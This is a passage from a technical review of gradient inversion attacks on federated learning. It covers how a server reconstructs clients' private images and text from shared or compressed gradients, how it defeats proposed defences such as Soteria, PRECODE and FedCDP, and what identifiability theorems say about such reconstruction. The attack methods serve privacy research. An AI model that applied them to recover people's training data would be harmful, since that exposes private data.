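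Many image classifiers, including the standard ResNets, use batch normalisation layers. For each channel of features, the layer subtracts the mean over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances, which the finished model uses instead of the batch's own values. Some federated systems have clients send these statistics along with the gradient. A ResNet-50 has about 53,000 of them, all of which describe the images directly.

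Yin and colleagues built their attack, GradInversion, around these numbers. Once it has the labels, it solves

minimise over x̂:  α Σₗ ‖ĝₗ − gₗ‖ + λ₁ TV(x̂) + λ₂ ‖x̂‖ + λ₃ R(x̂) + λ₄ ‖x̂ − x̄‖

where l runs over the layers and R is the mismatch in batch statistics:

R(x̂) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − μₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x̂) − σₗ²‖

Here μₗ and σₗ² are the means and variances that the attacker has for layer l, and μₗ(x̂) and σₗ²(x̂) are those that the guessed batch produces. Yin and colleagues went back to plain distance because, in their tests, it brought the gradients closer together than cosine distance did, even when they measured closeness by angle.

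The last term deals with misplaced objects. Convolutional networks respond similarly to an object wherever it is in the picture, so searches from different starting points put it in different positions. GradInversion runs eight searches at once, aligns their images, and averages them into a consensus image x̄. It then penalises each search's image for differing from x̄.

Yin and colleagues tested this on batches of eight ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. They aligned each reconstruction with the original before computing PSNR.

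| Method | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, the starting point | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Squared distance, labels unknown | 10.25 | 1.319 |
| Cosine distance and total variation | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| DeepInversion: labels but no gradient | 10.13 | 0.728 |
| GradInversion, running averages from the model | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion, exact statistics of the batch | 12.93 | 0.484 |

Much of GradInversion's advantage depends on having the exact statistics. With only the model's running averages, its PSNR was lower than that of Geiping and colleagues' attack, although its LPIPS was better. These results are for a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels. One with ordinary training leaked less, with an LPIPS of 0.584.

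Yin and colleagues also attacked batches of up to 48 images. To measure success, they searched the dataset for the image most similar to each reconstruction and counted how often it was the original. At a batch size of 48, they found the original for about 28% of the images. The share nearly doubled for images with unusually large gradients. Even good reconstructions had flaws. A diver was missing from one picture, writing was usually too blurred to read, and faces had eyes, noses and mouths in the wrong places.

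### Image generators as a prior

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, used a stronger description of what images look like. Their attack, GIAS, needs a generator from a GAN, which turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. One common generator uses a code of 100 numbers to produce a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 pixel values. Searching over latent codes instead of pixel values therefore leaves far fewer unknowns, and it excludes most images that look like noise.

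A generator cannot produce every photograph exactly, so GIAS works in two stages. With θ for the generator's own parameters, it solves

1. minimise over z:  D( g(G_θ(z)), g )
2. minimise over θ, with z fixed:  D( g(G_θ(z)), g )

where g(·) is the gradient that an image produces and g alone is the one the client sent. For a batch, each image has its own z and its own copy of θ. The first stage finds a plausible image quickly and then stops improving. The second adjusts the generator to fit details that it could not previously produce. The order matters, because changing θ from the start would give up the advantage of a small search space.

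Jeon and colleagues tested GIAS on batches of four ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with an untrained ResNet-18 as the client's model. The pixel search in the table is Geiping and colleagues' method.

| What the attacker adjusts | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.78 | 0.254 | 0.438 |
| Latent code only | 14.27 | 0.311 | 0.323 |
| Parameters of an untrained generator | 14.70 | 0.352 | 0.512 |
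| Latent code, then parameters (GIAS) | 15.58 | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with exact batch statistics | 15.52 | 0.351 | 0.365 |
| GIAS, with exact batch statistics | 16.31 | 0.431 | 0.286 |

The generator helped about as much as the exact batch statistics did. This is worrying for clients, who can refuse to send statistics but cannot stop a server from training a generator on public photographs. However, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted in *GIFD* that GIAS has to tune a separate generator for every image, which takes a lot of memory and time.

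The generator also compensated for missing parts of the gradient. When clients sent only the largest 1% of the entries in each layer, GIAS reached about the same PSNR as the pixel search did with the full gradient. Zhu and colleagues had believed that pruning just over 20% was enough to prevent reconstruction. The GIAS result shows that the protection from pruning depends on what the attacker knows about the data. It does not mean that 1% of a gradient is enough to recover the exact image, because both reconstructions were fairly poor, at about 14 dB.

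The attacker's prior knowledge of the data has to be roughly right. When Jeon and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs of faces using a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, searching over the latent code failed completely. They then trained a generator from the clients' gradients alone, using four rounds of updates from 200 clients. It learned to produce faces, and GIAS worked better with it than with the CIFAR-10 generator. A server that sees many updates may therefore be able to build its own prior.

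### Recovering an image and generating a plausible one

A strong prior can make a reconstruction look realistic even when it is wrong. DeepInversion, an earlier method by several of the GradInversion researchers, never uses the client's gradient. Given the label "panda", it generates a realistic panda that need not resemble the client's photograph. Its LPIPS in the table of ImageNet results was nevertheless slightly better than that of the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which does use the gradient, although its PSNR was worse. A good perceptual score can therefore reflect realism that comes entirely from the prior.

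Attacks that match gradients have a milder form of the same problem. In the ImageNet reconstructions by Geiping and colleagues, a capercaillie had bluer feathers than in the original, and an owl had larger eyes. The network had learned to associate these features with the class, and they replaced details of the actual bird. In GIAS, searching over the latent code alone often recovers the right kind of object but not the right pixels.

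The server can check a candidate by computing its gradient and comparing it with the client's. A match is good evidence if the data are identifiable, meaning that no other data would have produced the same update. Jeon and colleagues proved that, under this condition and for smooth networks, the search over z approaches the true image as the generator's own error goes to zero. But they also cited *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020), which showed that two different inputs can have the same gradient even in a large model. The server then can't tell from the gradient which input the client had, so which one it reconstructs depends on the prior.

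Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, separated the information supplied by the gradient from that supplied by the attacker's prior. They started the attack from the true image mixed with a known amount of noise, to simulate a prior of known quality. For Swin-T, an image transformer adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack recovered the image from any starting point, including pure noise, so the information must have come from the gradient. For MaxViT-T, the result depended on how much the attacker already knew, with reconstruction error (LPIPS) rising from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting image became noisier.

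A reconstruction that is only a plausible picture of the right class reveals little about a client's data beyond the label, which the server can usually infer from the last layer's gradient anyway. The nearest-neighbour test by Yin and colleagues is harder to pass with a generic picture, because the reconstruction must resemble one particular photograph more than all the others.

### Removing the attacker's extra knowledge

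In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) examined the assumptions behind these attacks. They found that the code of Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker the private batch's labels and exact batch-normalisation statistics. Yin and colleagues also relied on exact statistics for their main results. Federated learning does not require clients to share the labels or these statistics.

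Huang and colleagues first had clients withhold their batch statistics during training and release only overall averages at the end. Using these averages to normalise the guessed images gave poor reconstructions. A better attack normalised the guesses with their own statistics and used the overall averages as a prior, like the term R in GradInversion. For 16 CIFAR-10 images, this recovered much of the content but lost some details. For a single ImageNet photograph, it produced nothing recognisable, even though Huang and colleagues ran the attack five times and showed the best result from their test set.

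They measured the loss of quality on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, still giving the attacker the labels:

| Batch size | Average LPIPS, statistics known | Average LPIPS, statistics unknown | Best LPIPS, known | Best LPIPS, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The best reconstructions, which matter most to the people in them, degraded more than the average. The size of the average effect is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives 0.45 for batches of 16 with known statistics, which would halve the difference.

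Withholding the exact statistics is also not enough if clients still share their running averages after each step. Valadi and colleagues showed that a server can then work out the exact values. With the usual setting, the new running average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's value, and the server knows the old one because it sent it. So

batch value = 10 × new average − 9 × old average

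If a batch-normalization layer gives each new batch a weight of 0.1 and its running average goes from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch's value was 0.80. This calculation works only for a single local step. When a client trains on several batches before it reports, the statistics change with each batch. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that the earlier attacks cannot match such updates.

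Huang and colleagues then withheld the labels from the attacker. The methods of Zhao and Yin can identify which classes are in a batch, but not how many images belong to each. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so every batch of 16 contains repeated classes. When the attacker had to search for the labels along with the images, the reconstructions of such a batch became visibly worse, though Huang and colleagues gave no score for this. Repeats are less common on ImageNet, but if all 1,000 classes are equally likely, about two in three random batches of 48 still contain at least one.

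These results make the attacks of 2020 and 2021 look less dangerous for ordinary federated learning. But Huang and colleagues found that single CIFAR-10 images were still recognisable when the client pruned its gradient to 10% of its entries. They had given the attacker both the statistics and the labels, to see how much a client would have to prune in the worst case. They concluded that the client might have to keep 0.1% or less to be safe. Keeping 0.1% reduced their classifier's accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%. Lin and colleagues had lost no accuracy at that level on a different task, but they had used error feedback. Huang and colleagues attacked pruned gradients with the same objective as complete ones, so an attack designed for pruning could recover images even better.

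## 2020 to 2023: attacks redesigned for compressed gradients

Zhu and colleagues called pruning the most effective defence that leaves the training settings unchanged, because their attack failed when clients pruned about 20% of the gradient. But that attack compared a complete dummy gradient with the client's pruned one. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers corrected this mismatch and reported recognisable images from 5%, 1% and 0.1% of a gradient. Most of them also gave the attacker a stronger prior, so part of the detail in their reconstructions came from the prior rather than the client's update.

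### Comparing only what the client sent

The fully connected layer in the earlier example has the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the output errors (−0.3, 0.7) and a gradient with eight entries. If the client keeps only the three largest, the server receives this:

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0, 0.56, 0.35 | 0.7 |

The first row is gone, but the server can still recover two of the three inputs, 0.8 and 0.5, by division, as it could with four entries. The upper bound on the first input rises only from about 0.43 to 0.5.

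An attack that matches the complete gradient still converges to a wrong input, (0, 0.68, 0.42), even with the true output errors. More iterations would not help, because the squared distance is 0.158 for this input and 0.193 for the true one.

There are two ways to repair the objective. The attacker can compress the dummy gradient ĝ in the same way as the client did, or compare only the set S of positions that the client transmitted:

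D = ‖C(ĝ) − u‖²  or  D = Σ_{i in S} (ĝᵢ − uᵢ)²

The true input now has a distance of zero under either formula, but the formulas use the positions differently. If the attack compares only transmitted entries, (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) also fits perfectly, because those entries don't constrain the first input. If the attack compresses the dummy gradient, that guess fails, because its first weight entry for the second output would be 0.63, which pushes 0.35 out of the top three. However, compressing makes the top three change abruptly. An entry outside the dummy gradient's top three counts as zero and has no slope, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow to bring it back.

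Neither formula recovers the first input, so its value has to come from the prior. A prior that favours smooth images would set it to its neighbour's value of 0.8, or as close to that as the positions allow, but the true value is 0.2.

Signs need a different objective, since a dummy gradient made of real numbers will never equal a list of +1s and −1s. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, penalise a dummy entry only when it has the wrong sign:

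D = Σᵢ max(−ĝᵢ · sign(gᵢ), 0)²

If the client sent −1, a dummy entry of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the distance and a dummy entry of −0.3 adds nothing. This distance works when the signs come from a single example. When the server receives only an average of several examples' signs, the attack replaces the sign function with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1.

### From 70% kept to 0.1% kept

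Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested an attack at many pruning levels. The attack takes the label from the last layer and uses L-BFGS to minimise the squared distance between the reconstruction's gradients and the client's. It starts from a small patch of random values repeated across the image, which made the search faster and more reliable than starting from pure noise. The clients pruned their gradients using the method of Lin and colleagues, which includes error feedback.

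On each dataset the attack worked on every image down to a certain share kept, then failed on every image at the next level tested:

| Images | Lowest share kept with success | SSIM at that level | Share kept at which it failed | Iterations, full gradient | Iterations, lowest successful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70% | 0.93 | 60% | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 0.87 | 50% | 28.3 | 25.3 |
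| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 0.90 | 10% | 61.8 | 59.8 |
| LFW | 20% | 0.95 | 10% | 25.0 | 24.5 |

Wei and colleagues write that the attack also survived when 10% of gradient entries were kept on CIFAR-100 and LFW and 60% on MNIST, but their results show a success rate of zero there. They suggest that pruning protects less when there are more classes because the informative entries are then concentrated in fewer places.

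Moderate pruning also made the attack slightly faster, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the many unimportant entries that pruning sets to zero. The speedup was large only on MNIST, where the reconstructed images also got worse, with SSIM falling from 0.99 to 0.93. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (2025) has since proposed that attackers deliberately use fewer entries, matching only a selected subset of the gradient to make the matching problem easier to solve.

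Clients could still stop the attack on all four datasets by keeping only 10% of the gradient entries, which lowered test accuracy by less than two percentage points on each.

Yang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Using Highly Compressed Gradients in Federated Learning for Data Reconstruction Attacks*, report reconstructing data from only 0.1% of the gradient. Their attack, HCGLA, compresses the dummy gradient before comparing it with the real one. It starts from a generated image instead of noise to compensate for information lost in compression. It then optimises the image, filters it with a denoising network trained for the purpose, and optimises it again. Yang and colleagues describe this as a 700-fold improvement because, they say, earlier attacks needed 70% of the gradient. That baseline is too weak, since the attack of Wei and colleagues worked with 20% on two datasets, and Jeon and colleagues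 had already obtained rough images from 1% with a trained image generator.

A later experiment helps to separate HCGLA's objective from its prior. Hoang and Dao (2025), in *Enhancement of Objective Function in Image Recovery Attacks Under Gradient Compression Conditions*, compared three objectives on LeNet, starting from random noise each time. One was plain matching and another was HCGLA's comparison of compressed gradients. Their own objective ignores positions with small entries and adds two priors, total variation and a penalty on extreme pixel values. The table gives PSNR in decibels on CIFAR-100:

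| Share kept | Plain matching | Compressed dummy gradient | Selected entries plus priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.6 | 54.8 | 61.0 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 22.2 | 37.8 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 8.5 | 27.3 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 5.0 | 24.5 |
| 1% | 4.7 | 7.7 | 20.5 |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 7.4 | 16.0 |

With 80% of the gradient kept, compressing the dummy gradient was enough to turn a failed attack into a nearly perfect one. The 20% threshold was therefore an artefact of the objective, at least on this small network. But with 20% or less kept, HCGLA's objective hardly worked from a random start, so its reported success at 0.1% probably depends heavily on the generated starting image and the denoiser.

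Hoang and Dao's own attack degraded much more slowly, though they did not test the selection of entries and the priors separately. At 0.1%, its reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.22, meaning they preserved little of the image's structure. They also searched for the best weights for the two priors, which a real server could not do by comparing results with the original images.

The column for plain matching is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results of Wei and colleagues. Their algorithm does not compress the dummy gradient either, yet it recovered CIFAR-100 images with 20% of the gradient kept. They used a 20-layer ResNet and a different pruning method, which may explain part of the difference.

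### Searching for a smaller image

Yue and colleagues attacked larger pictures in a setting closer to real federated learning. Their clients held ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels and trained for five local epochs on a batch of 16, so the server saw only the total change. The attack has four steps:

1. Infer the labels from the last layer. In the experiments, they assumed that this had succeeded.
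2. Replace each dummy image with a smaller code. In the main version the code is simply the image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, which lowers the number of unknowns per image from 49,152 to 3,072.
3. Enlarge the code to full size, compute the update it would produce, and adjust the code until this resembles the client's update.
4. Enlarge the final code and pass it through an enhancement network. They trained this network to restore ImageNet photographs that they had shrunk, blurred and covered in noise.

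With uncompressed updates, this method produced images that looked much like the originals on LeNet, a seven-layer VGG network and ResNet-18, all without batch normalisation. Geiping and colleagues' attack recovered nothing meaningful in the same setting.

Yue and colleagues then had the clients compress their LeNet updates in three ways: 3-bit quantisation with fixed rounding, 3-bit quantisation with the random rounding of QSGD, and top-k with 5% kept. The main objects and backgrounds remained recognisable in all three cases. Their objective for pruned updates still compares them with the complete dummy update, so the attack's success on them must come from the smaller search space and the enhancement network.

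For signs alone, they changed the objective to

minimise over z:  ‖tanh(ĝ(z)) − sign(g)‖²

where z is the code. The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so an optimiser cannot follow its slope, whereas tanh has a usable slope near zero. For small entries, tanh(ĝ) is almost equal to ĝ, and the objective then rewards entries for having the right sign and for being large. The reconstructions had weak contrast and wrong colours. After Yue and colleagues stretched the contrast, the main object and the layout of the background were visible. The average SSIM was only 0.37, which they give as an example of a score that understates a leak.

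Their ablation, on uncompressed updates, removed each part in turn. Without the enhancement network, 100 iterations gave blurry, distorted images with some visible structure. Without the smaller code, the images were unrecognisable after 20,000 iterations, even after the enhancement network had processed them. With both parts, LPIPS improved from 0.7 to 0.2.

In the main version, the update can determine at most a 32 by 32 thumbnail, and any finer detail comes from the enhancement network. Yue and colleagues trained that network on ImageNet's training photographs and tested it on the similar photographs in the validation set. A server attacking medical scans would need a suitable collection of scans to get equally good results.

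They also built a version that produces sharper pictures using BigGAN, which generates realistic images of a given ImageNet class. It searches for a BigGAN image that resembles the first reconstruction, without using the update again, so all the added detail comes from the generator. In one example, the search started from an image of a Bernese mountain dog running in daylight and ended with one standing on grass in the dark, as in the client's photograph.

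To measure this, they had a classifier tag both pictures and divided the number of shared tags by the number of distinct tags. In the four examples they scored, the BigGAN version raised this similarity from 0.25–0.43 to 0.58–0.63, while PSNR fell from about 21 to 15 dB. Other images of the same class scored 0.25 on average, so the reconstructions revealed more than the label. But the method failed on crowded scenes, and the faces it produced did not reveal who the people were.

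Larger batches gave uneven results. In a batch of 128, the 16 best reconstructions were informative and the 16 worst were almost unrecognisable.

### Tests on Soteria, PRECODE and FedCDP

Yue and colleagues also attacked three methods that their designers had proposed specifically as defences:

- **Soteria** alters the features at one fully connected layer. It chooses the changes so that an image rebuilt from these features would differ as much as possible from the original. Yue and colleagues used its strongest published setting, which prunes 80% of that layer's features.
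- **PRECODE** inserts a random step into the model. An extra layer turns the features into the means and spreads of a normal distribution, draws a random sample from it, and passes on features computed from the sample.
- **FedCDP** limits the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise, which gives a formal differential privacy guarantee.

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021) reported in *PRECODE* that their module reduced the success rate of two existing attacks to 0%. The module draws a new random sample at every iteration, so the attacker's objective keeps changing while they adjust the dummy image. On a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, the attack of Geiping and colleagues succeeded on 42% of images without the module. Adding the module lowered test accuracy from 61.2% to 59.0%. Scheliga and colleagues counted a reconstruction as a success only if its SSIM was at least 0.6. By that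 standard, most of the recognisable images that Yue and colleagues recovered from gradient signs would count as failures.

The new attack needed little adaptation. Against PRECODE, the server also matched the gradients of the inserted layers, since it knows the whole model. Against Soteria, the server reconstructed the distorted image corresponding to the altered features, then used the enhancement network to clean it up. In both cases, the reconstructions had visible artefacts but were close to the originals.

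FedCDP also left most of the structure visible when the noise was as strong as the gradient. With noise a hundred times as powerful, some structure was still visible, and the model's accuracy had dropped severely. Yue and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the leak on ImageNet, so their results do not show the trade-off between the two for any single system.

They conjectured that some attack will always succeed unless the update contains almost no information about the data. The conjecture goes beyond what their experiments show. An update can contain a little information, enough to determine an image's label and main colours but not the rest of the image.

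### Generators and trained inverters

A trained network can replace the search altogether. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Generation-Based Gradient Leakage Attacks against Highly Compressed Gradients*, recover the features entering the last layer by division and let a generator turn them into images. This takes a few milliseconds. The attack, FGLA, works in three stages:

1. Before the attack, run public images through the model's convolutional layers and train a generator to turn the resulting features back into the images.
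2. Estimate each private image's features from the last layer's gradient.
3. Feed these features to the generator.

Dividing a class's averaged weight gradient by its averaged bias gradient normally gives a mixture of all the images in the batch. FGLA reduces the mixing by using the classes that are absent from the batch. Suppose a batch has two images, with features (2, 0) and (0, 4), which belong to the first and second of four classes, and the model gives every class a probability of 0.25. The first class then has an averaged weight gradient of (−0.75, 0.5) and a bias gradient of −0.25, so division gives (3, −2) as the features of the first image. An absent class has a weight gradient of (0.25, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.25. Half of each estimates what the second image added to the first class's gradients. Subtracting these halves leaves (−0.875, 0.25) and −0.375, and division then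 gives about (2.3, −0.7), which is much closer to (2, 0).

With a thousand classes, the estimate should be better because each wrong class has a much smaller probability. Images that share a class are still blended, which affects almost a quarter of the images in a random ImageNet batch of 256 if all classes are equally likely. Top-k is also likely to keep the entries that FGLA needs, because the output errors are largest for classes that are present in the batch.

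FGLA uses only these features from the update. They contain the information the classifier uses to label the picture, and the generator fills in the rest based on what it learned from the public images. Xue and colleagues trained the generator to minimise the squared error, which favours an average of all the pictures that fit the features.

Attacks that use generators can also appear to recover more than they do. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) presents GGL, an attack that searches the latent space of a pretrained generator with an objective adapted to each defence, including compression. It produced high-resolution faces and ImageNet pictures where earlier attacks failed. But *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) notes that GGL reconstructs only one image whatever the batch size, and suggests that the generator's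 training data may heavily influence the result. In *CGIR* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues avoided that influence by fitting a generator to the client's gradient without any public images. They concluded that pruning can still reduce the leak with a slight loss of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues trained a network to do the whole inversion. The server takes public images, computes their gradients on the current model, compresses them as the client would, and trains the network to predict the images from the compressed gradients. The attack does not need a special objective for each kind of compression, because the network is trained on gradients that are already compressed. For CIFAR-10, a plain three-layer network and about an hour and a half on one graphics card were enough.

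They compared this inverter with the attacks of Geiping and Jeon, after adapting both to compare only transmitted entries or signs. The table shows PSNR in decibels for single CIFAR-10 images:

| Client's model | Attack | Full gradient | Signs only | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Geiping and colleagues | 22.3 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| LeNet | Jeon and colleagues | 33.4 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| LeNet | Trained inverter | 24.8 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
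| ResNet-20 | Geiping and colleagues | 9.3 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-20 | Jeon and colleagues | 12.6 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-20 | Trained inverter | 18.0 | 19.4 | 17.0 |

The inverter was clearly the best attack on gradient signs, and the older attacks still did poorly after their objective was adapted. On ResNet-20, the inverter did better with signs than with full gradients. Signs contain strictly less information, so the inverter must have left much of the information in the full gradient unused, and a better one might recover more.

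The 15.9 dB for LeNet with 1% of the gradient kept is a modest result. An attacker who ignored the update and always guessed the average colour would score about 12 dB, because pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. This LeNet has only 15,000 parameters, so keeping 1% leaves 150 values from which to reconstruct an image of 3,072 numbers. Most of the detail has to come from what the inverter learned about CIFAR-10 in general.

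Wu and colleagues varied the public data to test how much the inverter depends on them. The inverter did almost as well with 5,000 images as with 50,000. Its error was very high when the public images came only from classes the client did not have. Adding 250 images from the client's classes was enough to beat the other attacks. Adding artificial images with realistic spatial frequencies was also enough, at least for signs. But when compression kept 1% of the gradient, the inverter with those artificial images only matched the attack of Jeon and colleagues, which used a generator trained on the right kind of data.

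The results for text are stronger evidence that the update itself leaks. Wu and colleagues froze the embedding layer, so its non-zero rows could not reveal the words. They compared the inverter with TAG, a gradient matching attack for text, and also trained a second inverter on nonsense, made by drawing each word independently according to how common it is. The table gives the percentage of words and word pieces that each attack put in the right position:

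| Client's task | Attack | Full gradient | Signs only | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences with BERT | TAG | 8.4 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Classifying sentences with BERT | Inverter trained on real text | 61.9 | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| Classifying sentences with BERT | Inverter trained on nonsense | 52.0 | 50.8 | 38.7 |
| Predicting the next word | TAG | 74.1 | 100.0 | 34.3 |
| Predicting the next word | Inverter trained on real text | 89.6 | 71.2 | 70.8 |
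| Predicting the next word | Inverter trained on nonsense | 91.1 | 88.1 | 86.2 |

An inverter trained only on random words learns nothing about grammar or likely phrases. In next-word prediction, it still recovered 86% of the text from 1% of the gradient, so the information must have come almost entirely from the update. The model had 1.1 million trainable parameters, so 1% of the gradient still provided 11,000 values for a passage of 16 tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction leaks more because the labels are the words of the text itself.

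The researchers were surprised by TAG's perfect score on gradient signs. They concluded that the objective adapted for signs happened to work better on this task than the normal objective for full gradients. The adapted objective did not work at all on BERT.

The prior mattered more in the BERT task, where training on real sentences raised the score from 39% to 59% when only 1% of the gradient was kept. The prior also caused plausible errors. For example, with 1% of the gradient, the inverter reconstructed the client sentence "the weights made the rope stretch over the pulley" as "the weights kept the rope stretched broke the pulley".

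### What the positions of the largest entries reveal

Top-k has a weakness that quantisation lacks, because the client has to send the positions of the entries it kept. For a single example, these positions can reveal the label even without the values. The output error for the correct class has size 1 − q_c, the sum of the other classes' probabilities, so it is at least as large as the error for any other class. Each row of the last layer's weight gradient is the same list of features multiplied by one class's error, so the entry with the largest absolute value is in the correct class's row. In the earlier example with three classes, the rows were (1.4, 0, 0.7), (−1.6, 0, −0.8) and (0.2, 0, 0.1). A client that sent only the position of the largest entry, −1.6, would reveal that the second class is correct.

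Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *OLIVE*, used this kind of leak to attack whole clients. They studied servers that process updates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that hides data from the server's operator. The operator cannot read the values in the sparse updates, but can observe which memory addresses the program uses when it adds them up, and these addresses correspond to the values' positions. An ordinary honest-but-curious server receives the positions directly and could run the same attack.

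The attacker needs some labelled test images. In each round it computes the current model's gradient for the images of each class, notes the positions of the largest entries, and compares them with the client's positions. The simplest comparison divides the number of shared positions by the number that appear in either set, and the attacker guesses the classes with the highest scores. Kato and colleagues also trained neural networks to make the comparison, which helped on MNIST but made little difference on the other datasets.

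The main tests simulated 1,000 clients, each with images from only a few classes. On CIFAR-100, where every client had two of the 100 classes, the attack identified those two classes with about 90% accuracy when 1.25% of gradient entries were kept and almost 100% when 0.3% were kept. It did poorly when 10% were kept. Stronger compression made this leak worse because the few remaining positions were the ones most closely tied to the labels. On MNIST, the attack worked about as well with 100 test images, ten per digit, as with 10,000.

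Two labels contain much less information than a photograph, but a label can be the most sensitive part of a medical dataset. An attacker also needs the label to choose the right class in a generator such as BigGAN.

Encoding the positions more compactly does not help, because the server has to decode them before it can add the entries to the model. Choosing positions at random does help, because the choice does not depend on the client's data. The transmitted values can still leak information, however, and Kato and colleagues note that top-k trains more accurate models than random selection, especially when clients keep less than 1% of the entries.

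## How many transmitted numbers are enough to determine the data

Some of the images in the last section were reconstructed from very short updates. Wu and colleagues' inverter used as few as 150 gradient values. A client might hope to compress its update so far that it cannot determine the data. If the client sends m numbers about a batch with B·n unknown values, the server has m equations for those unknowns. When m is smaller than B·n, many batches usually fit the same update.

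In the earlier example, the model is wx + c, with w = 1 and c = 0. For input x = 2 and label y = 1, the gradient is x(x − y) = 2 for the weight and x − y = 1 for the bias, and these two numbers determine the data. If the client sends only the weight gradient, every pair with y = x − 2/x fits, including (2, 1), (1, −1) and (4, 3.5). An attacker who already knows the label has one equation in one unknown, x² − x = 2, with solutions 2 and −1. If inputs cannot be negative, only the true input, 2, remains.

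### When many batches fit the same update

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, formalize this count as a theorem. They fix the labels, the starting weights and the training settings, and treat the update as a function of the batch. The function's Jacobian J has one row per number in the update and one column per input value. Its rank is the number of independent ways the update responds to small changes in the data.

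The theorem requires that the update change smoothly with the data near the true batch and that J have the same rank r throughout that neighbourhood. If r is less than B·n, the nearby batches that produce exactly the same update form a smooth surface of dimension B·n − r through the true batch. J has p rows, so r cannot exceed p and is always less than B·n when p < B·n.

Zhang and colleagues state the result for complete updates, but the argument also works with m transmitted numbers in place of p if the compression is smooth near the true batch. Random projection and random-k meet this condition because they are linear once the seed is fixed. Top-k meets it as long as small changes in the data do not alter which entries are largest.

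A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11.2 million parameters. The table shows how large a batch has to be before it contains more unknowns than the client sends numbers:

| Share kept | Numbers sent | Smallest batch with more unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11,200,000 | 3,646 |
| 10% | 1,120,000 | 365 |
| 1% | 112,000 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 11,200 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 1,120 | 1 |

At 0.1%, the client sends more numbers than three images contain (9,216) but fewer than four contain (12,288). A larger photograph, of 224 by 224 pixels, has 150,528 values, so 1% of this gradient is not enough to determine even one.

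A client can meet the theorem's conditions and still reveal nearly all of its data, for example by sending 3,071 of the 3,072 values in an image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no minimum distance between the batches that fit the transmitted numbers, so it does not rule out an accurate approximation. It also does not cover attackers with side information or further observations. Nor does it imply that data is recoverable whenever a client sends more numbers than there are unknowns.

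Sign compression is an extreme case because a small enough change in the data leaves every sign unchanged. The rank is therefore zero, and all batches in some neighbourhood of the true one produce the same message. But that neighbourhood may be tiny, since the signs of 11.2 million entries take up 1.4 megabytes, as much as 455 CIFAR images stored at one byte per value.

A second theorem by Zhang and colleagues concerns how close a reconstruction can get. They define leakage as 1 minus the average distance between reconstructed and true examples, as a fraction of the largest possible distance R. With probability at least 1 − 1/B,

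leakage ≤ 1 + c·√((ln 2 + ln B)/(2B)) − aΔ/(2R)

Here Δ is the average distortion that the defence adds to the gradient, a relates distances between gradients to distances between images, and c limits how much one example can affect the average error. For a batch of eight with c = 1, the middle term is 0.42, so the bound improves on the trivial limit of 1 only when the last term exceeds 0.42. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker's search converges to substitute data that match the distorted gradient. An adaptive attack that ignores the zeros left by pruning need not satisfy this assumption.

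### When a gradient provably determines the batch

Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, proved a result in the other direction. They studied a network with one hidden layer of h units,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

where σ is the activation function. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for the output weight aⱼ is

gⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the model's error on example i. The server knows every wⱼ, so each hidden unit gives it a measurement of the batch along a different direction. The recovery works as follows:

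1. The hidden weights come from a normal distribution and every output weight is 1/h. In a wide network, the errors rᵢ then hardly depend on any single hidden unit.
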